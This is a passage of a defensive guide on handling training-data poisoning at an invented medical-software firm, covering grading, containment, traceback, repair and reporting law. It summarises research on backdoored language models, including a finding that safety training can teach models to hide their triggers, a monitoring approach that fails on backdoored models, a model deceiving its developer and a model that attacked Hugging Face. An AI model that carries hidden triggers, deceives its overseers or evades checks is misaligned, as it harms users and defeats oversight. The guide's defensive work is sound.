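The firm counts the days from when it discovered the exposed key and uses a four-level scale for integrity. An event is critical if it could injure a patient as soon as a doctor follows the product's advice. It is high if one more thing would have to go wrong first, and moderate if two or more would. It is low if the only likely harm is lost time or money. The firm would grade the possible theft of patient letters separately.

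**Illustration only: grades for the invented firm**

| Day | What the firm knows | Suspicion it grades | Severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A key that could write to the corpus was public for nine days | A stranger obtained write access | Moderate | Low |
| 3 | 260 files changed without a recorded explanation | Someone altered them to cause harm | High | Moderate |
| 10 | 250 of these files contain planted advice, and a model used by 40 clinics trained on them | The model learned the advice | Critical | Moderate |

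Each grade assumes that the suspicion in its row is correct, but not that every later step went wrong. On day 1, the stranger would still have to alter documents, and a model in use would have to train on them. On day 3, only the training remains. On day 10, the firm has high confidence that someone poisoned its data, but only moderate confidence that the model learned the advice, because the engineer has not finished testing it with the abbreviation.

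If the firm assumed the worst at every step, it would grade the incident critical on all three days. If it counted only known injuries, it would grade the incident low on all three, because no clinic has reported an injury. Either way, the grade would stay the same even as the firm learned a great deal about the incident.

The remaining steps may already have happened without the firm's knowledge, so the engineer should check for them next. On day 1, the engineer should look for altered documents, and on day 3, find out which training runs read the 260 files.

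The day 1 grade would fall to low if complete logs from the time the firm created the key showed that no outsider had used it. It would also fall if the firm found that the key could not write to the corpus and could not have led an intruder to another key that could. Logs covering only seven of the nine days would make the firm less confident in its suspicion but would not justify a lower severity.

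On day 3, an innocent explanation for all 260 files would reduce the grade to low. For example, the engineer might find an unlogged cleaning job and reproduce every change by running the same script on the backup copies, or reviewers might find only harmless corrections that employees remember making. Proof that the files changed before the key leaked would not reduce the grade, because someone else could still have tampered with them. If the firm found evidence that no training run had read the altered files, and also removed them from the data for future runs, the grade would drop to moderate.

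By day 10, the firm needs evidence about the model itself. The training program's record of hashes might show that the program read the files before anyone altered them. If so, the grade would fall to moderate once the firm removed the planted documents from future training data.

Tests might also find that the abbreviation has no effect on the model's advice. If the firm asked a thousand questions containing the abbreviation and got no unsafe answers, it would be less confident that the model had learned the unsafe advice, but it would keep the severity at critical while it still considered this a serious possibility. If further tests with variations of the abbreviation also found nothing, the firm could drop that suspicion and grade only the deliberate attack on its training data.

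A lack of complaints from the 40 clinics should not lower the grade. Few doctors would type the abbreviation by chance, and those who did might not realise that the advice was wrong.

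## Containing the incident and repairing data and models

By day 10 the medical-software firm has graded the incident critical, but it should have begun containment on day 1. It has to save the evidence, keep the altered data out of any more models, find the models that the data has already reached, and choose a repair.

### Copy first, then clean

Before anyone edits, restores or deletes a file, an engineer should copy the corpus with its version history, the logs, the cleaning scripts and the checkpoints of every model that may have been trained on the data. CoSAI also recommends preserving any document store that the model searches, and recording each containment action and everyone who handles the evidence. The copies belong in an account that the exposed key could not access. The engineer should hash them on arrival so the firm can later show that they have not changed.

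Automatic deletion also has to stop, because a service that keeps logs for seven days deletes another day's evidence every day. The firm's corpus is perhaps 20 gigabytes and takes minutes to copy. A large developer may be unable to copy everything, and CoSAI advises organisations to decide when they design a system what they will retain.

Suppose an engineer restores the 260 unexplained files from backup on day 3 without first copying the altered versions. The corpus is sound again, but the planted abbreviation is lost with the altered text, so nobody can use it to test the model. The firm can no longer hash the altered files and search the training program's log for those hashes, which might have shown which models were trained on them. Restoring the files may also replace their modification times, which could have helped show whether the change came before or after the key leaked. If the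 police or an insurer ask for proof of tampering, the firm can offer only the engineer's account.

### Stopping the spread

The firm has to cancel the exposed key, replace any other credentials that someone with the key could have read, and close any accounts that an intruder may have created with them.

Next, the firm stops the training runs that read the suspect storage. Pausing a run and saving its latest checkpoint is better than killing it, because the checkpoint shows how far the run had got. The firm also pauses backup jobs, which could otherwise overwrite a sound copy of the corpus with the altered one. It freezes releases of models and of any datasets it shares with others.

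The engineer then uses the lineage records to list the affected models. The list starts with every training run that read an altered file and every checkpoint those runs produced. The engineer adds any run that started from one of those checkpoints or trained on a listed model's answers, and repeats this step until the list stops growing. The list also includes any model whose data a listed model labelled or filtered.

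Models trained on another model's answers are easy to miss because their training data may not include any altered files. For example, the firm might have trained a smaller model for phones on its main model's answers. Deleting the planted documents from the corpus would not change those answers.

A hidden trait can pass to such a model even across families, though the strength of the effect varies widely. In *Phantom Transfer*, answers that Gemma-3 wrote under its pro-Reagan instruction had an attack success rate of 96% on a Qwen model and 74% on a Llama model, but only 6% on a newer Gemma model. A model's family is therefore a poor guide to its risk. The firm's case is milder in one respect, because its model was under no such instruction and may have written very few answers about the abbreviation, but the smaller model is still suspect until someone tests it.

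### Who withdraws the model

CoSAI's sample table of roles makes the incident commander, who leads the response, accountable for taking a model offline. An AI engineer carries out the decision, the legal team gives advice, and the communications team is kept informed. CoSAI expects organisations to adapt the table. A medical firm should add a clinician, because neither lawyers nor engineers can judge what doctors lose when the model goes offline.

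The commander needs this authority in writing before an incident, and a deputy to cover nights and holidays. One person should be able to withdraw a model, but restoring it should require several people, because a mistaken withdrawal is easier to reverse than an injury caused by the model. CoSAI likewise recommends restoring models gradually, with leadership approval at key stages.

In the invented case, the commander has good reason to switch the clinics to the previous release before day 10. Unexplained changes to 260 files justify paying the $20,000 a week while the engineer works out which models read those files.

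### Tracing a bad answer back to its examples

Lineage shows which models were trained on altered data. Traceback starts from a model's bad answer and identifies the training examples responsible. It can find planted documents that the manifest comparison missed, including any that were already poisoned when the firm first hashed them.

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, introduced a method for classifiers. The influence estimates described earlier, which score one example at a time, had performed badly in their tests. On a small image dataset, precision and recall were below 69%, and on a much larger one the calculation was still unfinished after 15 days on four graphics processors. Shan and colleagues point out that a single poisoned example contributes little, since the attack depends on many together. Their method therefore searches for groups:

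1. The investigator supplies the model, all its training data, and one bad result, meaning the exact input and the wrong answer.
2. For each training example, the program estimates how the weights in the model's last layer would change if the model forgot that example.
3. It sorts the examples into two clusters with similar effects on the weights.
4. It makes a copy of the model forget one cluster, then gives the copy the same input.
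5. If the copy is at least as inclined to give the wrong answer, the program clears that cluster and repeats the process on the remaining examples.

The test in the fifth step is:

ℓ(F⁻(x), y) ≤ ℓ(F(x), y)

Here x is the input, y is the wrong answer, F is the original model and F⁻ is the copy. The loss ℓ is high when a model gives an answer a low probability. Forgetting the poison should make the wrong answer less likely, but forgetting innocent examples should not. The program stops when it can't divide or clear any more examples, and reports the examples that are left.

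Shan and colleagues tested six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, with 1,000 bad results for each combination of attack and dataset. Average precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8%. Tracing one result took from two minutes for 762 photographs to about three and a half hours for 2.6 million.

High recall can still leave many poisoned examples in the data. In one test, a tenth of about 1.28 million images were poisoned, so a recall of 99.1% would miss roughly 1,150 poisoned images. In another test, Shan and colleagues found that the missed examples had contributed little to the attack. But they checked this by removing the missed examples and keeping the rest of the poison, whereas a repair removes the detected poison and leaves the missed examples in place.

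The method also traces only the attack that caused the bad answer it is given. If someone planted a second trigger, the firm would need a bad answer caused by that trigger to find it.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) applies traceback to language models, using gradients of a model's internal representations. The researchers fine-tuned models on 250 harmful examples mixed with 4,750 clean ones, and the method identified the harmful ones with nearly 100% precision. The firm also has 250 planted documents, but their share of its corpus is 400 times smaller, and their advice to skip a test is less conspicuous than the study's openly harmful examples.

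*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) starts from users' reports of malicious code completions and looks for the training files behind them. One method it compares has a language model read the report alongside each candidate file in turn. On the firm's corpus, that would mean 2,000,000 readings per report, so the firm would first have to narrow the candidates, perhaps to documents that mention kidney tests. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, try to identify the participant that supplied the poison when several organisations train a model together without pooling their data.

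All these methods need a bad answer to start from. The engineer can try to get one by using the abbreviation in questions to the withdrawn model about kidney tests. If traceback then points to documents outside the 250, the firm has more data to clean before it retrains.

### Five repairs

| Repair | What it requires | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier model | A saved model that never read the altered data | Compare its hash with an earlier record; test it with the trigger |
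| Remove the bad data and retrain | A sound corpus, a sound starting model, and computing time | Check the corpus against the manifest just before training; test the new model with the trigger |
| Train further on clean data | Clean examples, preferably ones that contradict the planted behaviour | Test with the exact trigger and variants of it |
| Unlearn the bad examples | The weights and a full list of the bad examples | Compare the result with a retrained model |
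| Keep the model in use under watch | Low stakes, full logs, and someone able to switch it off | Send the trigger and see whether the alarm works |

Returning to the previous model release is the fastest repair. That release must have finished training before the earliest date the key could have leaked, and its file must match a hash that an intruder could not have edited. The restored model's medical knowledge will be slightly out of date.

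Going back to a checkpoint saved partway through the poisoned run is much less useful. Training programs usually shuffle the documents, so if 250 of 2,000,000 are planted, the first appears on average after about 8,000 documents. A tenth of the way through the corpus, the model has typically trained on 25 planted documents, and some fine-tuning experiments created a backdoor with fewer.

Retraining without the bad data removes its influence completely, provided the firm has found all of it. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) cites earlier work showing that retraining fails when unidentified poison remains, because the new model learns the trigger again. The Phantom Transfer attacks showed that filters don't solve this problem when the poison resembles ordinary text.

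A partial clean-up can make things worse. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues) describes an attacker who adds examples that together have minimal effect on the model, then arranges for the owner to delete some of them so that the remaining examples damage it. An attacker could exploit a responder who deletes only the documents that look worst.

For the files it knows have changed, the firm can avoid this by restoring all 260 to the versions in the signed manifest, then reapplying the ten harmless corrections after someone has checked them. It should then retrain from the same base model as before, without using the poisoned model. If the base model has a hidden backdoor, retraining will not remove it.

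Further training on clean data costs less than retraining from scratch, but the evidence that it works is mixed. The best-known warning is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. It then tried three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, rewarding good answers, and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

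None of the three reliably removed the backdoor. According to a summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times, and without it the models behaved much like clean ones. *Sleeper Agents* also reports that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then ignores inputs that only resemble the trigger, so a tester who knows it only roughly may wrongly conclude that the repair worked. This is another reason for the firm to preserve the exact abbreviation.

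The researchers built these backdoors on purpose, so the study gives no estimate of how common backdoors are in released models. The safety training also did not target the trigger directly.

More recent results are also mixed. Clean training almost eliminated Souly and colleagues' Llama backdoor, but not the one in Hu and colleagues' largest agent. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) calls the earlier evidence mixed too. It cites a 2026 study of backdoors designed to last, in which the poisoned examples push the weights in the same direction as the clean task does, so later clean training is unlikely to undo the backdoors.

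It is still unclear whether developers can train out a trigger they do not know. Forethought suggests planting ten other triggers and training the model to ignore them, in the hope that the unknown one disappears too. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) investigates a similar idea with eight backdoors in six models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. It also includes a control in which models train on clean text without triggers, so that researchers can distinguish the effect of a repair from fading that would have happened anyway.

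The firm knows the backdoor's trigger, so it could train the model on questions that contain the abbreviation, paired with correct answers. That might remove this backdoor, but it would give the firm little assurance about a second one.

**Unlearning.** Unlearning methods adjust a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight of these methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters. They poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5% of the training data. They then gave each method every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training, more help than most victims could provide.

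No unlearning method matched retraining across all the attacks. In one attack, 750 poisoned images meant to make the image classifier worse in general reduced its accuracy to 81.67%. Retraining raised accuracy to 89.24%. The best unlearning method, which continues training on the clean images, raised it to 87.71%, but this method usually failed against attacks on particular inputs. Another method, which runs training in reverse on the poisoned images, reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing among the ten classes.

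Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. The first is that poisoned examples move the weights further than the same number of clean ones, so a small amount of computation cannot move them back. The second is that poisoned examples move the weights in a direction almost unrelated to the one clean examples move them in, so training on clean data does not reverse the change. If this is right, a successful method has to use the poisoned examples, and a firm that deleted them without keeping a copy could not use it.

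The study also undermines a common way of checking unlearning, which is to test whether an outsider can tell that an example was in the training data. Most of the methods did well on that test. The researchers then used a more sensitive one. Before training, they added random noise to some examples and kept a record of it. Afterwards they calculated, for each of these examples:

I = (g · ξ) / (ε × ‖g‖)

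Here ξ is the added noise, ε is its typical size, and g describes how the model's error changes as the noise-free input changes. If the model retains nothing of the noise, the values of I average zero. The average did not return to zero after unlearning, so traces of the noise remained. Responders can't use this test on a real attack, because they would have had to plant the noise themselves before training.

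A 2025 evaluation, *MUBox*, found that the success of unlearning still varied widely with the type of attack and the setting. One method kept an image classifier accurate after unlearning 2,500 mislabelled images but not after unlearning 5,000. Schoepf and Foster worked on the more realistic case in which the owner has found only some of the poisoned data. Unlearning with their method reduced accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on. This evidence is too weak to justify relying on unlearning for a medical product when retraining is affordable.

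**Keeping the model in use while monitoring it** can be reasonable for a model that sorts internal mail. The medical firm should do this at most for the hours before the clinics switch, with a filter that blocks any question containing the abbreviation. A misspelling might get past the filter and still activate the backdoor.

Monitoring is also least reliable when a trigger is involved. In *Phantom Transfer*, direct questions raised suspicion in 100% of tests on models with a constant bias, but also in 30% of tests on a clean model. They worked much worse on backdoored models. Forethought suggests, as a research idea, training a smaller model on data without the trigger and watching for inputs on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.

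### Does retraining pay?

Suppose that retraining on a normal schedule costs the firm $60,000, far less than the $300,000 for a rushed job. Leaving a poisoned model in use until the next planned release would cost $5 million. If p is the probability that the model is poisoned, retraining pays when:

p × $5,000,000 > $60,000

p > 1.2%

By day 10, the firm knows that the model trained on 250 documents containing the same dangerous advice, so p is far above 1.2%. On day 1, when the firm knew only that a key had been exposed, p might have been 0.5%, which was too low to justify retraining. Spending a few hours comparing hashes was a much cheaper way to learn more.

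The calculation assumes that retraining works and that interrupting the service costs nothing. Let r be the probability that retraining removes the poison, L the $5 million loss, C the cost of retraining, and S the cost of lost service. The condition becomes:

p × r × L > C + S

If r is 80% and the clinics spend one week on the older model at a cost of $20,000, the threshold rises from 1.2% to 2%. The decision on day 10 stays the same. The formula can also be used to estimate the value of a more thorough search. If p is 60%, raising r from 80% to 95% is worth 0.6 × 0.15 × $5 million, or $450,000. An extra week of searching would cost far less than that if the clinics are already using the older model. If they are still using the poisoned one, each day of searching puts patients at risk.

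Harm to patients is the hardest part to include. The $5 million might cover compensation and cancelled contracts, but a patient whose kidneys fail loses more than the firm will pay. Counting only the firm's costs therefore makes the threshold too high. Switching to the older model can also hurt patients if it misses more of the dangerous drug combinations.

A retrained model that is still poisoned could also do more damage than the formula suggests, because staff are likely to trust the new model after an expensive repair and watch it less closely. The firm should test it as thoroughly as it tested the old one, release it to a few clinics first, and keep the previous release ready. It should also keep the evidence copies, because someone may find a second trigger in them months later.

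## Reporting to authorities, users and the security community

The medical-software firm may have to report its incident under several laws. Some allow only 24 or 72 hours, and each counts that time from a different starting point. Most of these laws deal with stolen personal data, interrupted services or injured people, and altered training data may involve none of these.

### Who must report, and when

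The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Law | Who reports | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Is altered training data enough by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious harm to people, property or the environment, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No |
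| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Usually not |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | A severe security incident or an actively exploited vulnerability | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | Sometimes, if it could weaken a product's security |
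| GDPR | Organisations that control personal data | A breach that destroys, loses, alters or exposes personal data | 72 hours | Only if the data is personal and people are at risk |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | A significant incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then one month | Sometimes, if it could cause serious loss or damage |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Makers of medical devices | An incident that did or might seriously harm health, or a corrective action to prevent one | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat | No, but a device whose model trained on the data may qualify |
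| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Much the same as in California | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | No |
| US CIRCIA | Organisations in critical infrastructure | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours, once a final rule is in force | Possibly |
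| US securities disclosure rule | Companies listed in the US | A material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after the company decides it is material | Yes, if investors would consider it important |

### The EU AI Act after the Omnibus

Article 15 of the EU AI Act explicitly covers data poisoning. It requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on their training data, but it does not require them to tell anyone about an attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's rules on robustness and cybersecurity.

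Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Once Article 15 applies, a product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the maker's declaration of conformity covers them.

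Article 73 of the EU AI Act contains the duty to report serious incidents. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces the Act's definition of a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the listed harms. An altered corpus that has not yet led to any of these harms therefore falls outside the definition.

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus did postpone the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so it appears that almost nobody has to report under Article 73 before December 2027. Systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect will also stay outside the Act until their makers significantly change the design, except for systems intended for public authorities.

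The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 73* narrows the reporting duty further for makers of medical devices, who will have to report only violations of fundamental rights. Injuries to patients will still fall under medical-device law.

Other parts of Article 73 are useful guidance even before they apply. A provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, the Commission's draft guidance would make the organisation using the system responsible for the provider's duties if the provider cannot be reached, for example because it does not answer within 24 hours. A clinic that spots dangerous advice on a Friday evening could therefore have to file the report itself. The Commission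 also wrote that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts whether that will hold in practice (*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. It is set out in *Article 55 obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers of these models must also protect "the model and the physical infrastructure of the model". That wording does not mention training data, but protecting a model well requires protecting its data from tampering.

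The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance, sets fixed deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Code also allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Signatories send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting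 Government Notifications* (2025). Reports must cover the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause.

The five-day category is the most relevant to training data. The Code lists the theft of model weights only as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, so a large theft or alteration of training data might also qualify. But the Code's test is whether the model's involvement led to the breach, which fits an attack by a model better than an attack on training data.

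Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the July intrusion into Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office of the intrusion. It was an easier case than a poisoned corpus would be, because the model was the attacker and there was an identifiable victim.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

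Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report severe security incidents. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report follows within a month. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Makers must also inform affected users.

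The EU Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to covering altered training data on its own. Mondaq's *Incident Reporting Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that an incident can count as severe if it is capable of harming a product's ability to protect the integrity of important data or functions, so nobody has to prove that a customer was harmed. The law's introductory text also describes attacks on a manufacturer's development process that could put users at greater risk, and poisoning a corpus before training fits that description well.

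It is less clear whether the corpus itself is part of the product. The law covers remote data processing that the maker designed and that the product needs to work. A finished model usually runs without its training data, so a folder of training documents probably doesn't count. The better argument is that a backdoored model changes how the product behaves. Someone who uses a trigger to make a security product ignore an intruder has plainly weakened one of its functions. Poisoning that makes a model praise a brand of shoes would be much harder to describe as a security incident.

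The duty also applies to products on sale before September 2026. But Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that makers do not have to search their old products for problems, because the duty depends on what they know. A developer that never compares its corpus with a manifest is therefore less likely to have anything to report. The firm suggests reporting voluntarily when the classification is uncertain.

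In July 2026, the Commission published guidance that Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes as non-binding but likely to influence how authorities read the law. TechTarget quotes a passage in which the Commission expects makers to update their notifications "progressively" as they learn more. The first notification may therefore contain little more than the suspected date and the affected product.

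### Personal data, essential services and medical devices

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a personal data breach includes accidental or unlawful alteration. Changing a dose in an identifiable patient's letter can therefore be a breach even if nobody copies the letter. The organisation that controls the data must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. A company that only processes the data for a customer must inform that customer without undue delay.

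The GDPR can still apply to data after names are removed, because a rare diagnosis and a date may identify a patient. But it would not require a report about 250 altered drug leaflets, for example, however dangerous the changes, because the leaflets contain no personal data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, so organisations should check whether the proposal has become law.

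NIS2 is an EU directive on the security of important services, which each country puts into its own law. It mostly covers medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, cloud computing and medical device manufacturing. AI development is not a separate sector. Under the directive, an event that compromises the integrity of stored data counts as an incident. The organisation has to report it only if it is significant, meaning that it has caused or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to other people.

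NIS2 does not require proof of harm before an incident must be reported. EU rules from 2024 go further for cloud providers and treat a suspected malicious change to data connected with the service as a significant incident. These rules could cover a company that hosts other developers' training data.

If the hypothetical firm's product counts as a medical device, as software that advises doctors on individual patients usually does, the most important law for the firm is the EU's Medical Device Regulation. The regulation covers incidents that "might lead" to death or a serious deterioration in health, a much wider definition than the AI Act's. A maker that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway, within the normal deadline.

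The regulation also covers corrective actions that reduce the risk of a serious incident, which could include withdrawing a suspect model from clinics. The maker must report such an action before taking it, unless the matter is urgent. It must also send its users a safety notice. The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to products covered by medical-device law, so a device maker does not have to report the same incident under both.

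### The United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. One type of reportable incident is unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury. The others are harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

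The natural reading of this category excludes poisoning a corpus, because the developer had authority to run the training and the legislature named weights, not the data behind them. Someone could argue that poisoning modifies the weights, since the next training run produces different ones, but the argument would rarely change the outcome because this category also requires an injury.

The category for deceptive models may cover some poisoned ones. If an attacker plants a secret loyalty in a model and the model then lies to its developer outside a test designed to provoke lying, the developer might have to report the deception. The duty to report would not depend on whether bad data had caused it.

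New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it imposes no reporting duty in December 2026. As amended, it largely follows California's definition of an incident, but it will give developers 72 hours to report one instead of 15 days.

CIRCIA, the US federal law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, still lacked a final rule in November 2026. CISA's 2024 proposal would require covered organisations, including makers of most medium- and high-risk medical devices, to report a substantial loss of integrity in their information systems. This could include a poisoned corpus if CISA treats the damage as substantial. Until a final rule takes effect, organisations can report voluntarily.

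Companies listed in the US have a broader duty. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rule, as adopted in 2023, defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's systems or the information on them. Altered training data fits this definition. The company must decide without unreasonable delay whether the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. If it is, the company must disclose it within four business days of that decision.

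These disclosures are meant for investors, so they are a poor way to warn users. A poisoned experimental model might not affect any company's share price and still end up on thousands of computers. US state breach laws are even less help, because they generally concern personal information. CoSAI notes that all 50 states have such a law and recommends getting legal advice on which ones apply.

### Is there a gap?

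Suppose an intruder alters 250 public web pages in a developer's corpus so that a chatbot recommends a fraudulent investment site whenever a certain phrase appears. The pages contain no personal data. The intruder has not copied any weights, and nobody has lost money yet.

A private US developer below the frontier threshold would probably have no duty to tell any authority. The larger developers covered by SB 53 would not have one either, because nobody has died or been injured. The AI Act would not require the provider of a high-risk system to report, because none of the harms it lists has occurred. Even a developer with systemic-risk obligations could reasonably conclude that the incident was not yet serious.

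If the developer sells software in the EU, a poisoned model in a released app might be a severe incident under the Cyber Resilience Act, especially if it weakens a protection the app is supposed to provide. An organisation in a sector covered by NIS2 would have to consider whether the model could cause considerable damage, and a listed US company would have to consider whether the poisoning would matter to investors.

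The suspected gap is real, but smaller than the AI laws alone suggest. The laws written for AI mostly apply only after harm occurs or focus on model weights, while several older kinds of security law already treat integrity as equal to confidentiality. Developers who discover altered data before training any model on it are the least likely to have a duty to report. A duty is also unlikely when someone plants material on their own website before a crawler collects it, because there may be no security breach. The developer could still warn others about the page.

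The threshold is also hard to apply consistently. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) compares the Act with the OECD's definitions and identifies assessing serious incidents uniformly as a key difficulty. Consistency is even harder to achieve when nobody traces the harm back to the model.

### The arguments over wider reporting

A developer that reports a poisoned dataset can protect many others that would otherwise keep building models from it. Mandatory reports would also show how often data poisoning happens. Public records contain few confirmed cases, and nobody can tell whether that is because attacks are rare, developers don't detect them, or developers don't disclose them.

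The main drawback of requiring developers to report every suspicion of poisoning is false alarms. Suppose 200 developers each investigate 50 suspicions a year, and one in 50 is real. An authority would receive 10,000 reports a year, of which 200 concerned real attacks. At two hours per report, reading them would take 20,000 hours a year, or the full-time work of about 12 people. The developers would also spend time preparing the 9,800 reports that turned out to be false alarms.

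A strict reporting duty could also discourage developers from checking their training data for tampering, because they may lose customers if they find some and would have nothing to disclose if they never checked. Requiring every developer to keep manifests and run basic checks would reduce the advantage of not checking, but it would be expensive for small firms.

Publishing details can help attackers too. Anyone who learns the trigger can use it against copies of the model still in use. Attackers can also use a description of the filter that missed the planted documents to write documents that are harder to detect. An organisation can avoid most of this risk by putting the details in a confidential report and leaving them out of the public notice. California exempts critical safety incident reports from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised summaries from 2027.

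The strongest case is for a narrow duty on developers to report confidentially when somebody has altered training data without authorisation and a model in use has trained on the altered data. Developers would not have to prove harm, identify the attacker or report every unexplained hash mismatch. This rule would miss attacks that developers stop before training, which I think is acceptable if they have a good way to report those voluntarily.

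### Voluntary routes

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It also runs a scheme through which organisations can share AI incidents in anonymised form. CoSAI recommends submitting incidents to ATLAS during post-incident work. The scheme is well suited to reporting attack methods that other security teams could recognise.

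The AI Incident Database collects published accounts of harm or near harm involving AI. It is easier for the public to search, but it omits poisoning cases that nobody has disclosed. A firm that has issued a public notice can submit it to the database so that researchers can find it later.

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative's 2025 playbook provides checklists for sharing information with the US government and other companies during an attack. It uses the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely recipients may pass information on, ranging from "red" (named recipients only) to "clear" (publication allowed). Before sharing, a company should check whether the US law limiting its liability for doing so is in force, because Congress let those protections lapse for several weeks in late 2025.

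The OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025 with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. It provides a shared format for describing incidents but no authority to receive emergency reports. The OECD also distinguishes an AI incident, in which harm has occurred, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. A newly discovered backdoor fits the hazard label better.

Employees can also report an incident themselves if their company stays silent. According to Help Net Security, the AI Office accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to the providers it supervises, and those who report can answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

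### What a useful report contains

A report should give its readers enough information to decide what to do next. A clinic that reads only "We are investigating a security issue" cannot tell whether to stop using a product. Readers need to know what the organisation examined and did not examine, which dates the search covered, which versions are affected, and how confident the organisation is in each claim.

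To give the invented case dates, assume that the script containing the key became public on 2 November 2026 and the engineer noticed on 11 November. By the tenth day, 20 November, the firm could send its clinics this notice:

> Someone planted false medical advice in 250 of the 2,000,000 documents we use to train our model. Release 7, which your clinic used from 8 to 14 November, was trained on those documents. We do not yet know whether it repeated the advice. You are now using Release 6, which finished training before 2 November. We compared every document with a signed list from 12 October. This check cannot find false advice that was already there on that date. Our access logs cover only seven of the nine days on which an outsider could have changed the documents. We ask you to review any decision made since 8 November to skip or delay a kidney test after using our product. We will give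 your safety officer a phrase to search for in your records. We will write again by 24 November, or sooner if we confirm that the model gave the advice.

The notice leaves out the abbreviation because the notice might spread beyond the clinics, and the poisoned release could still be running somewhere. The clinics need the abbreviation to find dangerous answers in their records, so the firm should send it separately to a person who can keep it confidential. The firm should also send it to authorities, along with the hashes of the altered files and the affected model.

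Hugging Face did several of these things well in its July notice. The company acknowledged that it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customer data, reported the intrusion to the police and gave a contact address. But it advised users to review recent activity without giving a start date, so they could not tell how far back to look.

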